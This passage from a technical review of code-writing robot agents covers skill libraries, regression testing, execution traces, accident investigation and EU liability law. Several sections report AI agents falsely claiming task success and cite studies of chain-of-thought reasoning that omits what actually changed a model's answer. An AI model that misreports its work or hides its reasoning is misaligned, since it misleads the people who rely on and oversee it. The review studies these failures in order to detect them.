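where V is the skill's success rate minus an allowance for uncertainty. This gives 89% for a skill with V = 0.2 and 26% for one with V = 0.9. Reviewers benefit because reliable skills seldom change, but a rare fault in a reliable skill may take longer to disappear.

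### Regression tests

A *regression test* checks whether tasks that used to work still work after a change. LRLL, a 2024 system that Li and colleagues describe, periodically turned repeated code into shared functions and then replayed its earlier tasks. If a task that had worked now failed, the system put the earlier solution, rewritten to use the new functions, back into its memory.

A revised skill has to be tested on tasks other than the one that prompted the change. Li and colleagues describe a case from the DynaHarness system in which a revision extended a routine for putting objects into a microwave to every other fixture in the kitchen. The new version passed a direct comparison with the old one. But in the next full evaluation, the robot had 79 fewer successes on tasks that involved placing an object on a stove, and restoring the old version brought them back.

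A test of a changed skill also has to include enough runs to catch occasional failures. Shi and colleagues undo a merger of skills if the success rate on three recent tasks drops by more than 20%. If each task runs once, a change that makes the robot fail one time in ten will cause no failure in 73% (0.9³) of such tests.

Li and colleagues cite a study in which an agent revised a harness, keeping a revision only if it beat the current version on the same cases. With 100 runs per round, success on held-back cases rose from 51% to 67%. With 5 runs per round, it fell to 47%, so the final version was worse than the original.

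The RPG system accepts a revised skill or prompt only after it passes a suite of practice tasks. Over fifteen rounds, its success on 22 tasks rose from 28.6% to 95.0%. RPG wasn't tested without the suite, so it's unclear how much the suite contributed. RoboBridge was tested with and without its validation step. Removing the step lowered success from 83% to 69% on one set of LIBERO-PRO tasks and from 94% to 63% on another.

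A first check that takes little compute can save simulator time. In *Predictive Code Worlds*, Wang and colleagues first run each revised skill with predicted return values in place of a simulator, and also replay it against recorded trials. Code that raises an error goes no further. This would catch a call to a deleted function, but a skill that releases a cube too high may raise no error.

### Versions, mergers and deletions

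ASPIRE tests a note only once, when the note enters the library, and Lu and colleagues acknowledge that it may later become outdated or misleading. A builder can make retesting easier by storing a record with each skill:

```python
{"skill":     "place_on", "version": 4,
 "source":    "stacking task, practice layouts 51-65",
 "judge":     "placement_check, version 2",
 "functions": {"get_pose": 3, "move_to": 7},
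 "robot":     "arm 1, camera calibration 12"}
```

If someone discovers that `placement_check` accepts misplaced objects, the harness can suspend every skill that passed this check. Li and colleagues describe a similar rule, proposed in a technical report on 123 rounds of automated skill discovery, under which each stored conclusion expires when the evaluator used to reach it changes.

The same report gives a rare measure of how much human work a library can require. The agent made 847 proposals and accepted 57 changes, but the robot never completed the target task in 486 attempts. People made 113 repairs to the harness, about twice the number of accepted skill changes. One perception skill grew to 3,056 lines with 33 thresholds, and reviewing it once would take 8 to 15 hours at the reading speed assumed earlier. The ratio of repairs to accepted changes may not hold in other projects, but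 this one shows that the number of accepted skill changes is a poor measure of progress.

A system can also need less human help as it learns. Li and colleagues cite one that stores corrected examples of household tasks. It needed 0.74 human corrections per example in the first half of its learning and 0.21 in the second. These figures don't measure how long people would need to review the whole library.

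Merging similar skills leaves less code to review. Shi and colleagues merge duplicates and replace special cases with a general skill that takes a parameter. For example, `open_middle_drawer` and `open_bottom_drawer` could become `open_drawer(which)`. But the bottom-drawer program described earlier tilts the gripper because the handle is too low for a level one. If the merged skill leaves out the tilt, it could pass every test on the middle drawer and still fail on the bottom one.

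A harness can delete skills that often fail, but only if its judge detects enough of the failures. Suppose it deletes every skill with a recorded success rate below 30%, and the judge accepts 35% of failed runs. A skill that never works will then have a recorded success rate of about 35% and stay in the library, however often the robot tries it. Before deleting a skill, the harness should use `affected_by` to find the programs that would stop working.

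Only adding entries to a library, without ever revising them, works poorly. A version of RoboBridge that did this succeeded in 44% and 57% of trials on two sets of tasks, compared with 83% and 94% for the full system.

### A new camera, robot or model

A skill can stop working even if nobody changes its code. In SEAR, Wang and colleagues took programs that Opus 5 had developed for one set of tasks and moved the scene camera. Success fell to 9% because the programs calculated positions from the camera's old location and never checked whether it had changed. A VLA trained on the same tasks kept 69%. Under seven other hardware faults, the programs succeeded in 90% of trials because they located the object again before each movement.

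A builder can guard against a moved camera by fixing a marker to the table and measuring it before each run:

```python
if distance(find("marker"), MARKER_POSITION) > 0.005:    # 5 mm
    stop("The camera may have moved. Recalibrate it.")
```

To adapt a skill to a new arm, a small model can edit just the lines that depend on the robot, as in the system of Choi and colleagues described earlier. When the model regenerated whole skills instead, success fell from 83% to 27%. Small edits also leave a reviewer fewer new lines to read. The builder still has to retest the whole skill, because the new arm may have a different reach or a weaker grip.

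Repair notes can help on a new robot too, but the resulting program is new code and needs its own approval. Lu and colleagues took notes that ASPIRE had written for a simulated arm and gave them to an agent programming a real two-armed robot. With the notes, the agent wrote a program for opening and pushing a drawer that succeeded in 11 of 20 trials, while an agent without them never produced a working program. For putting a bowl on a plate, both agents' programs succeeded in all 20 trials, but the agent with the notes used about 40% fewer tokens.

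When the language model is replaced, a stored function that doesn't call the model runs the same code as before, so its test results remain valid. But the new model may call the function at the wrong moment or misapply a note, so the builder has to test the programs the new model writes.

Li and colleagues found no robot study that changed the camera, the robot or the available functions in a controlled way and then measured what share of a stored code library still worked. Without such figures, a builder can't predict how many skills will still work after an upgrade and should plan to retest every skill the change could affect.

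## Executed code and written reasoning as records of what the robot did

When a stored skill fails, somebody has to find out what the robot did and why. The program is better evidence than the language model's written reasoning because the interpreter runs it, so the robot's commands follow from the code and the values it received. A model can write sensible reasoning and then choose a movement that doesn't depend on it. But the code on its own is an incomplete record, because it doesn't include what the cameras and detectors reported during the run.

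### What follows from the code

Suppose the stacking program contains these lines:

```python
pose = get_pose("green cube")
if pose.confidence < 0.6:
    pose = last_seen["green cube"]      # from an earlier picture
move_to(pose.x, pose.y, target_z, pose.yaw)
```

If the log shows a confidence of 0.41, the program used the old position. An investigator can also work out that a confidence of 0.8 would have made it use the new one.

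In simulation, such a record can be enough to repeat a run. Lyu and colleagues replayed the logged calls and programs from the 491 failed attempts in CodeActionBench. In 481 cases the replay matched the original attempt in its order of actions, number of simulation steps and final outcome, and the recorded positions agreed to within 5 millimetres. A real robot would not repeat a run this closely, because friction and camera noise vary.

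When a model makes one tool call at a time, the log of calls is as good a record of the commands as executed code, but it lacks the rule that connects one call to the next. An investigator could show the model a different confidence value and ask what it would do, but the answer may vary between requests. With a vision-language-action model (VLA), the investigator can edit the camera image and rerun the network, which gives an exact answer for that image only.

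### What the text leaves out

The interpreter ignores comments and attaches no meaning to function names:

```python
def release_when_supported(name):
    # Make sure the object rests on something first.
    open_gripper()
    log(f"{name} placed on a firm surface")
```

This function opens the gripper and writes the reassuring message every time, even when the gripper is in mid-air, so the message shows only that the last line ran. Somebody could also write code that looks harmless but does something else, so an auditor should give the logged calls more weight than the names and comments.

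The text doesn't show which commands the robot completed either. *HexaShell* includes a listing of one simulated episode, in which a model wrote five short pieces of code for a pressing task. The last command sends the robot to its home position, but the simulator registered success and ended the episode 12 steps into that movement. The listing also leaves out the pictures the model received between pieces of code. Without them, a reader can't tell what was at the pixel coordinates in the listing, such as (244, 266).

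Across CodeActionBench, 4,045 of 18,367 robot actions (22%) did not complete, mostly because the planner rejected the request or the arm stalled. In 2,783 of those cases the simulation had already advanced, so the robot may have moved something before it stopped. A reader who assumes that every line of code took effect will often be wrong about where objects ended up.

Even a full list of calls doesn't explain why the model chose them. *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (2026) reports that a failure may become observable several skills after the decision that caused it. In the stacking task, for example, an off-centre grasp may do no harm until the gripper opens. An error message identified the type of problem for only 36% of the objects that robots failed to handle correctly. Another 47% of these failures came to light only when the evaluator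 checked the goal.

### A complete record of a run

ASPIRE's execution trace is a good model for the record. Besides each call's arguments and return values and the images from just before and after it, Lu and colleagues store whether the call succeeded, overlays that mark what the detector found, and any object poses, candidate grasps and planning results. A shortened trace of the stacking example might be:

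```
14  get_pose("green cube")                 14:02:07.31 to 14:02:07.52
    returned x 0.412, y -0.085, confidence 0.41
    image 2291, taken at 14:02:07.29
15  move_to(0.380, -0.120, 0.060, 0.0)     14:02:07.53 to 14:02:09.87
    status: reached
```

The arm went to a point 4.7 centimetres from the detector's latest estimate of the cube's position, which confirms that the program used the old position. Image 2291 can show which position was right.

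In the failed radio task described earlier, the trace also ruled out other explanations. The detector had found the radio and returned its position, but the navigation calls kept returning a planning error. The agent could therefore leave the detector's prompt and the grasp alone and change only the approach.

For a real robot, Lu and colleagues add timestamps, each image's identifier and age, and a flag for missing or outdated images. Their system also reports a hash of stored programs' source code. They point out that a successful status confirms only the commanded motion, so the agent has to judge from measurements and images whether the task is done.

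The trace has a gap between calls. ASPIRE doesn't give its agent the full video, so if someone nudges the cube and withdraws their hand during a two-second movement, the frames before and after may show only that the cube has shifted. A builder who wants to investigate accidents should record continuous video on the same clock as the trace.

| Record | What it settles | Counterpart for a VLA |
|---|---|---|
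| Exact program, functions and settings | Which rules applied | Exact weights and settings |
| Each call with its arguments, return value and status | Which branch ran, and with what numbers | Each action chunk, the robot's state and the random numbers used |
| Images before and after each call, and those the detectors used | Whether a measurement was wrong | Every image the network received |
| Versions of the language model, detectors, libraries and calibration | Whether a rerun uses the same software | The same, apart from a separate language model |
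| Times from a single clock | Which came first, the picture, the command or the contact | The same |

A VLA's record can be equally complete, but its entries are harder to interpret. *LEAF* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of how robots recover from their own failures, was released with recordings of two camera views, the robot's state and its action, all logged 20 times a second. Thirty seconds of recording contain 600 actions, and the numbers alone don't show what any of them was for.

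### Whether the reasoning caused the action

Many models write a *chain of thought*, a text in which they work towards an answer or action. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) calls this text *faithful* if its steps correspond to the process that produced the answer. Researchers can't easily observe that process, so they test faithfulness indirectly.

One way to test whether a model relied on its written reasoning is to change the text and see whether the answer changes. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) describes experiments from 2023 in which researchers cut the reasoning short or inserted errors, and models could still reach the correct answer. If an error in one step doesn't change the answer, the model probably didn't rely on that step.

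Another method is to plant a hint. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours a certain option. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the model's reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. In the rest, the reasoning argued for the answer without mentioning the hint that had changed it.

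Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. A model may give the same answer to two contradictory questions and justify each with a different argument. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* looked for this and found that models trained to reason at length were generally more faithful than others, though not entirely faithful.

Later work qualifies the earlier findings without overturning them. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites evidence that faithfulness depends on the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning. It also distinguishes faithfulness from *monitorability*, how well a reader can follow what a model is doing from the text. Reasoning can appear faithful and still be hard to monitor if it leaves out key factors. The paper cites another study suggesting that a model's internal draft may be more faithful than the explanation shown to the user, which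 is a reason to log the draft where the developer provides it.

Most of these tests used written questions, so their percentages don't apply to robots. A model that calculates a grasp position step by step may depend more on its written reasoning than one that recognizes the answer to an exam question. But written reasoning and instructions don't necessarily control the robot's motion. Without obstacle checks, the SafeHarness agent often disturbed obstacles despite instructions in its prompt to avoid them.

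The same caution applies to VLAs that write a caption before they act. A builder can test such a policy by changing the caption from "grasp the bowl" to "open the drawer" while keeping the image the same. If the arm still reaches for the bowl, the caption doesn't explain the movement. This test is worth running because the trained copy of π0.5 put the soup in the basket without any instruction.

### False reports of success

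A robot's own report that it has finished is the easiest written record to check. In *RAPID*, the battery-dismantling study mentioned earlier, Allen, Conway and colleagues (2026) asked language models to use a real robot arm to remove the last five of 68 parts from a battery's top cover. Each model had to find the parts in an inventory file, remove each one and mark it as removed.

In one condition, the model had to find the right function among about 40 that the robot's software offered, and 13 of 30 trials failed. Eleven of these failures were the false reports of success described earlier, in which the robot had removed at most one of the five parts. In the other two, the robot removed all five parts but the file still listed them as present. When the researchers supplied the removal function as a ready-made tool, all 30 trials succeeded and the file was always correct.

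The models were small (GPT-4o-mini and two versions of Qwen 3.5), so the failure rate is weak evidence about current frontier models. The ready-made tool also meant the model didn't have to search through dozens of functions, which may account for much of the improvement. But the study shows that relying on a written record alone can be dangerous. The researchers had discharged their battery, but this type runs at 800 volts, and a worker who trusted such a file could act on false information about the battery.

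If a file lists five removals when the robot attempted none, checking it against a log of calls would reveal the error. This check would not catch a removal that the robot attempted but failed to complete. In separate tests on 204 fasteners, the robot removed 97% when a person had taught it the positions and 57% when it relied on a single camera estimate. The inventory should therefore change only after a measurement confirms that the part is gone.

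Stronger models make fewer false reports. The counts from CodeActionBench, which hides its verdicts from the agents, show how far a reader can trust a report of success:

| Agent | Reports of success | False reports |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 57 | 3 (5%) |
| Claude Opus 5, benchmark's harness | 49 | 13 (27%) |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 41 | 11 (27%) |
| Six other models | 100 | 47 (47%) |

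These percentages depend on how often the robot succeeds, because an agent that rarely completes a task has more opportunities to make a false report. In 345 of the 491 failed attempts, the agent made no claim, usually because it had run out of tool calls or time. A harness should record these attempts as "no report", not as admissions of failure.

False reports become more common when a failure is hard to see. In LEAF, Xie and colleagues built 40 simulated tasks around hidden difficulties, such as a transparent lid on the box where the robot must put cubes. On this task and one other with subtle visual cues, agents claimed success in 85% of failed attempts. The agent had looked at the scene after the final release in only 14% of these false claims.

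### What reasoning can add

The lid task also shows why a builder should keep the model's written reasoning. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 lowered a cube until the arm stalled, then released it. The calls show the stall and the release, and the reasoning also shows that the model noticed the stall and mistook the lid for the floor of the box. The model later described the cubes as "all resting flat and verified" while both lay on the lid.

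In 69% of the false claims by GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 on the two tasks, the reasoning mentioned something unusual and explained it away. Opus 5.5 helped label these cases, and people reviewed the labels. The reasoning may not contain everything that led to the release, but it shows that the model detected the evidence and misinterpreted it.

That helps with repairs, because a developer who saw only the calls might adjust the speed or force of the descent. Opus 5.5's success rate rose to 88% when Xie and colleagues told it about the hidden cause, but only from 0% to 13% when they asked it to verify every goal condition.

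A reviewer can also use the written reasoning to catch a misread instruction before the robot moves. If a model mistakenly writes that it should announce the result in the print room, the reviewer can correct it without tracing the program. The reasoning can also explain an odd command, such as a sideways movement meant to clear the camera's view.

The harness should store the model's written reasoning with a timestamp and label it as the model's own account. Reasoning written before a movement may have influenced it. An explanation the model writes after an accident can't have caused the movement, so an investigator should treat it as a hypothesis to check against the trace.

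## Investigating an accident from logged programs

After an accident, an investigator who has the exact program and the values it received can rerun its decisions, then change one value at a time to see which ones mattered. But a rerun can't recover what nobody recorded, such as a camera image that the harness didn't save. European law will soon require some records of this kind, though not a complete execution trace.

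### A constructed case

The following accident is fictional. A robot arm is stacking a red cube on a green one and lowers the red cube onto a technician's hand. The controller's force limit stops the arm, but the technician has a bruised hand. The relevant part of the program was:

```python
gx, gy, gz, g_yaw = get_pose("green cube")
hand_seen = sees_hand(near=(gx, gy))       # the only check for hands
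pick_up("red cube")
if not hand_seen:
    move_to(gx, gy, gz + 0.04, g_yaw)      # lower the red cube
    open_gripper()
```

The harness logged each call and its result but saved no images:

```
14:02:07.5  get_pose("green cube")               returned 0.412, -0.085, 0.020, 0.0
14:02:07.6  sees_hand(near=(0.412, -0.085))      returned False
14:02:07.7  pick_up("red cube")                  returned True
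14:02:15.5  move_to(0.412, -0.085, 0.060, 0.0)   stopped at force limit
```

The robot measured the scene eight seconds before it lowered the cube. Either the detector missed a hand that was already there, or the technician reached in later. Both would have produced exactly this log, but the first calls for a better detector or another camera, while the second calls for checking again just before the descent.

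The program's text shows that the program never checked for a hand again after 14:02:07.6, so only the controller could still react to one.

The investigator could tell which of the two explanations is right from the picture that `sees_hand` used. If the picture shows the hand, the detector missed it. If it shows the green cube with nothing around it, the hand arrived later. If the arm blocks the view, the investigator needs video from another camera. A picture from just before the descent would not help, because the hand would be in it under either explanation.

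An end-to-end policy's log might answer this question better. A policy of the π0 type that finishes each one-second chunk of actions before processing a new picture would have received about eight pictures in that time, and a log that kept them would show roughly when the hand appeared. But the log would contain no rule about hands, so to find out whether the hand influenced the movement, the investigator would have to edit the hand out of the last picture and rerun the network. Even if the actions then changed, the editing itself could be the reason.

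### Securing the evidence

Once the technician is safe, the investigator should copy the logs before anybody restarts the robot, because many recorders overwrite their oldest entries. An aircraft's flight recorder typically holds 17 to 25 hours of data, while a car's may hold only 30 seconds (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, *Robot Accident Investigation*, 2020). The investigator should also photograph the cubes, the arm and the camera mounts. If the harness has a coding agent, the agent may treat the accident as an ordinary failed run and repair the program, so somebody has to disconnect it and block software updates.

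To confirm which program ran, the investigator next calculates the fingerprints of the saved program, its functions and the detector's weights, and compares them with those the harness logged at the start of the run. If any differ, a replay would use different code or weights from the run under investigation.

Clock differences can also mislead an investigator, because a robot and a security camera usually keep separate time. Suppose a security camera did film the table. The arm starts its descent at 14:02:15.5 in the robot's log and at 14:02:17.9 in the video, so the camera's clock is 2.4 seconds ahead. The hand reaches the green cube at 14:02:09.1 in the video. Without a correction, it seems to arrive 1.5 seconds after the check. With the correction, it arrived at 14:02:06.7, 0.9 seconds before the check, and `sees_hand` failed to report it. Comparing a second event in both records, such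 as the start of the pick-up, shows whether the gap between the clocks is constant.

### Replaying the calls

To replay the run, the investigator replaces each function with one that returns the logged value:

```python
def sees_hand(near):
    entry = log.next_call("sees_hand", near)   # error if the log has another call here
    return entry.returned
```

The investigator replays the program from the log without moving a robot. The program goes through its branches again, and the investigator compares every call with the log. If a movement command differs from the logged one, either the program is the wrong version or it depended on something the log leaves out, such as a random number.

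Before changing any values, the investigator should list the possible causes, including those outside the program. Winfield and colleagues cite a Finnish study of 25 severe accidents with robots and similar machines between 1989 and 2006. Only about 20% happened during undisturbed automatic operation, and many happened while somebody was dealing with a fault. The list should therefore include why the technician reached in.

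For the analysis, Winfield and colleagues recommend a method called *why-because analysis*. It links the accident to earlier events, and also to things that should have happened but didn't. The test for each link is whether the later event would still have happened without the earlier one. A replay can carry out part of this test:

| Change | Result of the replay | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| `sees_hand` returns `True` | No descent | If the hand was there at the check, detecting it would have prevented the accident |
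| `get_pose` returns a position 5 mm to the side | Descent 5 mm to the side | An error of this size probably made no difference |
| The program checks for hands again before the descent, and the check returns `True` | No descent | A second check would have prevented the accident if the detector had recognized the hand |

When an investigator reruns the program with a changed value, the log can supply the results of its calls only while the program follows its original path. If the change sends the program into a recovery routine that measures the cube again, the log has no result for that call, and the investigator needs a simulator or a new physical test.

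### What a replay cannot reproduce

A replay reproduces the program's commands but not the physical events of the accident. To estimate how hard the cube pressed on the hand, the investigator could have the arm lower it onto a force sensor several times. The results will vary with the exact position, and a sensor is stiffer than a hand.

Timing may not repeat when the program is rerun either. A busy computer or a slow route planner may have caused the long pick-up. A planner that searches at random can find a different route the second time, so the harness should log the route.

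A remote model is the hardest component to test after an accident. If `sees_hand` sends its picture to a vision-language model on a provider's server, and the provider has since updated the model, a new request tests the new version. Even the old version may answer differently each time it receives the same picture. The investigator can query it many times to estimate an error rate, but only the log records what it answered before the accident. A detector that runs on the robot's own computer, with saved weights, avoids most of this problem.

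### From the ethical black box to staged accidents

In 2017, Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed that robots should carry an *ethical black box*, like a flight recorder. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) describes a version that also records the internal state of a robot's ethical reasoning, and says this should reveal exactly why the robot made a wrong decision. That is realistic when the robot's reasoning follows written rules, but not when a neural network makes the decision.

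Winfield and colleagues (2020) illustrate their framework with a fictional accident. Rose, an elderly woman, falls at home, and her assistance robot doesn't raise the alarm. The robot's log doesn't record the fall, but it shows that the robot kept losing its connection to the sensors in the flat and asked aloud for help. A cleaner adds that she regularly wiped the robot with disinfectant, which had almost certainly damaged the robot's own sensors. Investigators could not have discovered the use of disinfectant by replaying the code.

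*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) turns the idea of an ethical black box, a data recorder for robots, into a draft standard. Data flows only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder can't disturb the robot. Each entry has the recorder's time and the robot's time, in case the clocks differ. The robot can log a numbered decision, such as turning left, with an optional reason, such as "obstacle detected".

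The draft was written for social robots, and its suggested settings would record too little for the cube robot. It makes camera pictures optional and suggests one every ten seconds for slow robots. At that rate, an eight-second gap has a one-in-five chance of containing no picture. Logged times can also be wrong. In the draft's sample log, one entry has a time almost 11 seconds earlier than the entry before it. That is probably a copying error, but in a real log an investigator would have to find out whether a clock had jumped.

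Winfield, Webb and colleagues (2024) tested such a recorder in *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation*. Volunteers acted out two incidents with a real powered exoskeleton, a wearable frame that helps its user lift loads. The volunteers who investigated did not know the script. In the main incident, the wearer dropped a box and fell. Every value in the log went to zero at that moment, and the investigators correctly concluded that the exoskeleton had lost power. Zeros can also come from a broken data connection, so a recorder with its own battery should log the supply voltage separately.

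The other incident remained unresolved. The wearer had argued with a colleague, who fell, and the investigators had to determine whether the wearer had pushed him. The log showed no arm movement, but they had little confidence in this because a fault had kept the muscle sensors' readings out of the log. The recorder also took only one reading per second, and a push can be shorter than that.

In March 2018, an automated test car operated by Uber killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found from the car's data that its sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. But the software kept changing its classification of her, for example from vehicle to bicycle, and discarded its record of her earlier positions each time, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. When it recognized the danger,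 a built-in one-second delay, meant to prevent false alarms, postponed braking. The delay and the discarding of earlier positions were design decisions that engineers could find in the software and change. The logged classifications showed that the software had failed to recognize her correctly, but not why.

### Tampering, gaps and privacy

An investigator also has to know whether anybody has changed the log. The 2022 draft gives each entry a checksum, a short code calculated from its contents. This reveals accidental damage, but anyone who edits an entry can calculate a new checksum. A harness can make this harder by chaining the entries:

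hᵢ = SHA-256(hᵢ₋₁, entryᵢ)

Each fingerprint h depends on all earlier entries, so changing the logged result of `sees_hand` changes every fingerprint after it. Someone with full access could recalculate them all, so the harness should regularly send the latest fingerprint to a computer that neither the robot's operator nor the coding agent controls. The chain can't show that an entry was correct when the harness wrote it, so the generated program should not be able to write to the log directly.

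If log entries are numbered, an investigator can tell whether one is missing. But some events, such as Rose's fall, never produce an entry, so an empty log is weak evidence that nothing happened.

Continuous video would probably have settled the case of the technician's hand, but it also records everybody who works nearby, and a robot in a home may record private conversations. One compromise is to keep only the last few minutes of video and save them permanently when the arm reaches a force limit or somebody presses the emergency stop. This would have preserved the decisive picture, which was about eight seconds old when the arm stopped, but footage of near misses that trigger neither condition would be lost.

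### Records that European law requires

From 20 January 2027, the European Union's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) requires machines to be able to identify the software they need to operate safely, and to collect evidence of any change to their software or configuration. Their control systems must support a log of interventions and new versions of safety software, and the log must remain available for five years after each upload. Machines that have "self-evolving" behaviour and operate with a degree of autonomy must also be able to record data on the safety-related decisions of their software-based safety systems, and the data must remain available for a year.

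These duties require much less than an execution trace. If the cube robot relies on the controller's force limit to protect people, the one-year record might cover the stop but not the call to `sees_hand`. If the manufacturer instead relies on `sees_hand` as a safety function, the record probably has to include its decisions. The regulation requires both logs only to show a national authority that the machine complies, so it does not give an injured person a right to see them.

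Authorities can also request the source code or programming logic in a machine's technical documentation if they need it to check compliance. The regulation defines source code as the currently installed version of the software, written so that people can understand it. A frozen program fits this definition, but a VLA's weights do not obviously fit, and a program that the robot used once and then replaced is no longer the installed version.

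Article 12 of the AI Act also requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically, and it was due to apply to such systems in machinery. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, in force since 27 July 2026, removed machinery from the article's direct scope. The European Commission must instead add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. These will cover only AI that is high-risk because it is a safety component or is itself the machine, so they may not apply to every model that writes robot programs.

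### Who has to explain a program that no person wrote

An injured technician who wants compensation from the manufacturer would rely on a different law, the European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024). It treats software as a product and covers products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, a date corrected in May 2026 from 9 December. Claimants have to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but they don't have to prove negligence.

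If the technician's claim is plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence it has, as far as this is necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets and ask for the evidence in an easily understandable form. A manufacturer could meet that request more easily with a short program and its trace than with a VLA's weights and action numbers.

If the manufacturer doesn't disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect, or its link to the injury, if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely. The manufacturer can try to disprove either presumption.

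The manufacturer cannot disclose a picture it never saved, so the technician might have to rely on the presumption for difficult cases. The technician could also cite the program, which shows that the robot lowered the cube eight seconds after its only check for hands. The court may reduce the compensation if the technician was partly at fault for reaching in.

The directive has no exemption for code that no person wrote. Several companies may have to answer for it:

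- **The robot's manufacturer** is liable for a defective robot, including defects in software that it supplied or authorized after the sale. A company that builds a robot for its own use counts as a manufacturer too.
- **The provider of the language model** may be liable if the model counts as a defective component. A remote model that the robot can't work without appears to fit the directive's definition of a component. A court would still have to decide whether one dangerous program makes the model defective.
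- **A company that modifies the robot** takes on the manufacturer's liability if the change is substantial and outside the manufacturer's control. Under the Machinery Regulation, a change is substantial only if the manufacturer did not foresee it and it creates or increases a risk that requires new protective measures. A new stacking program on a robot sold to run generated code would probably not qualify. Removing the force limit so that a program can press harder might.

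These companies have no human author to ask what the program was meant to do. They can produce the original request, the model version, the model's written reasoning, the test results and the approver's name only if the harness stored them with the code.
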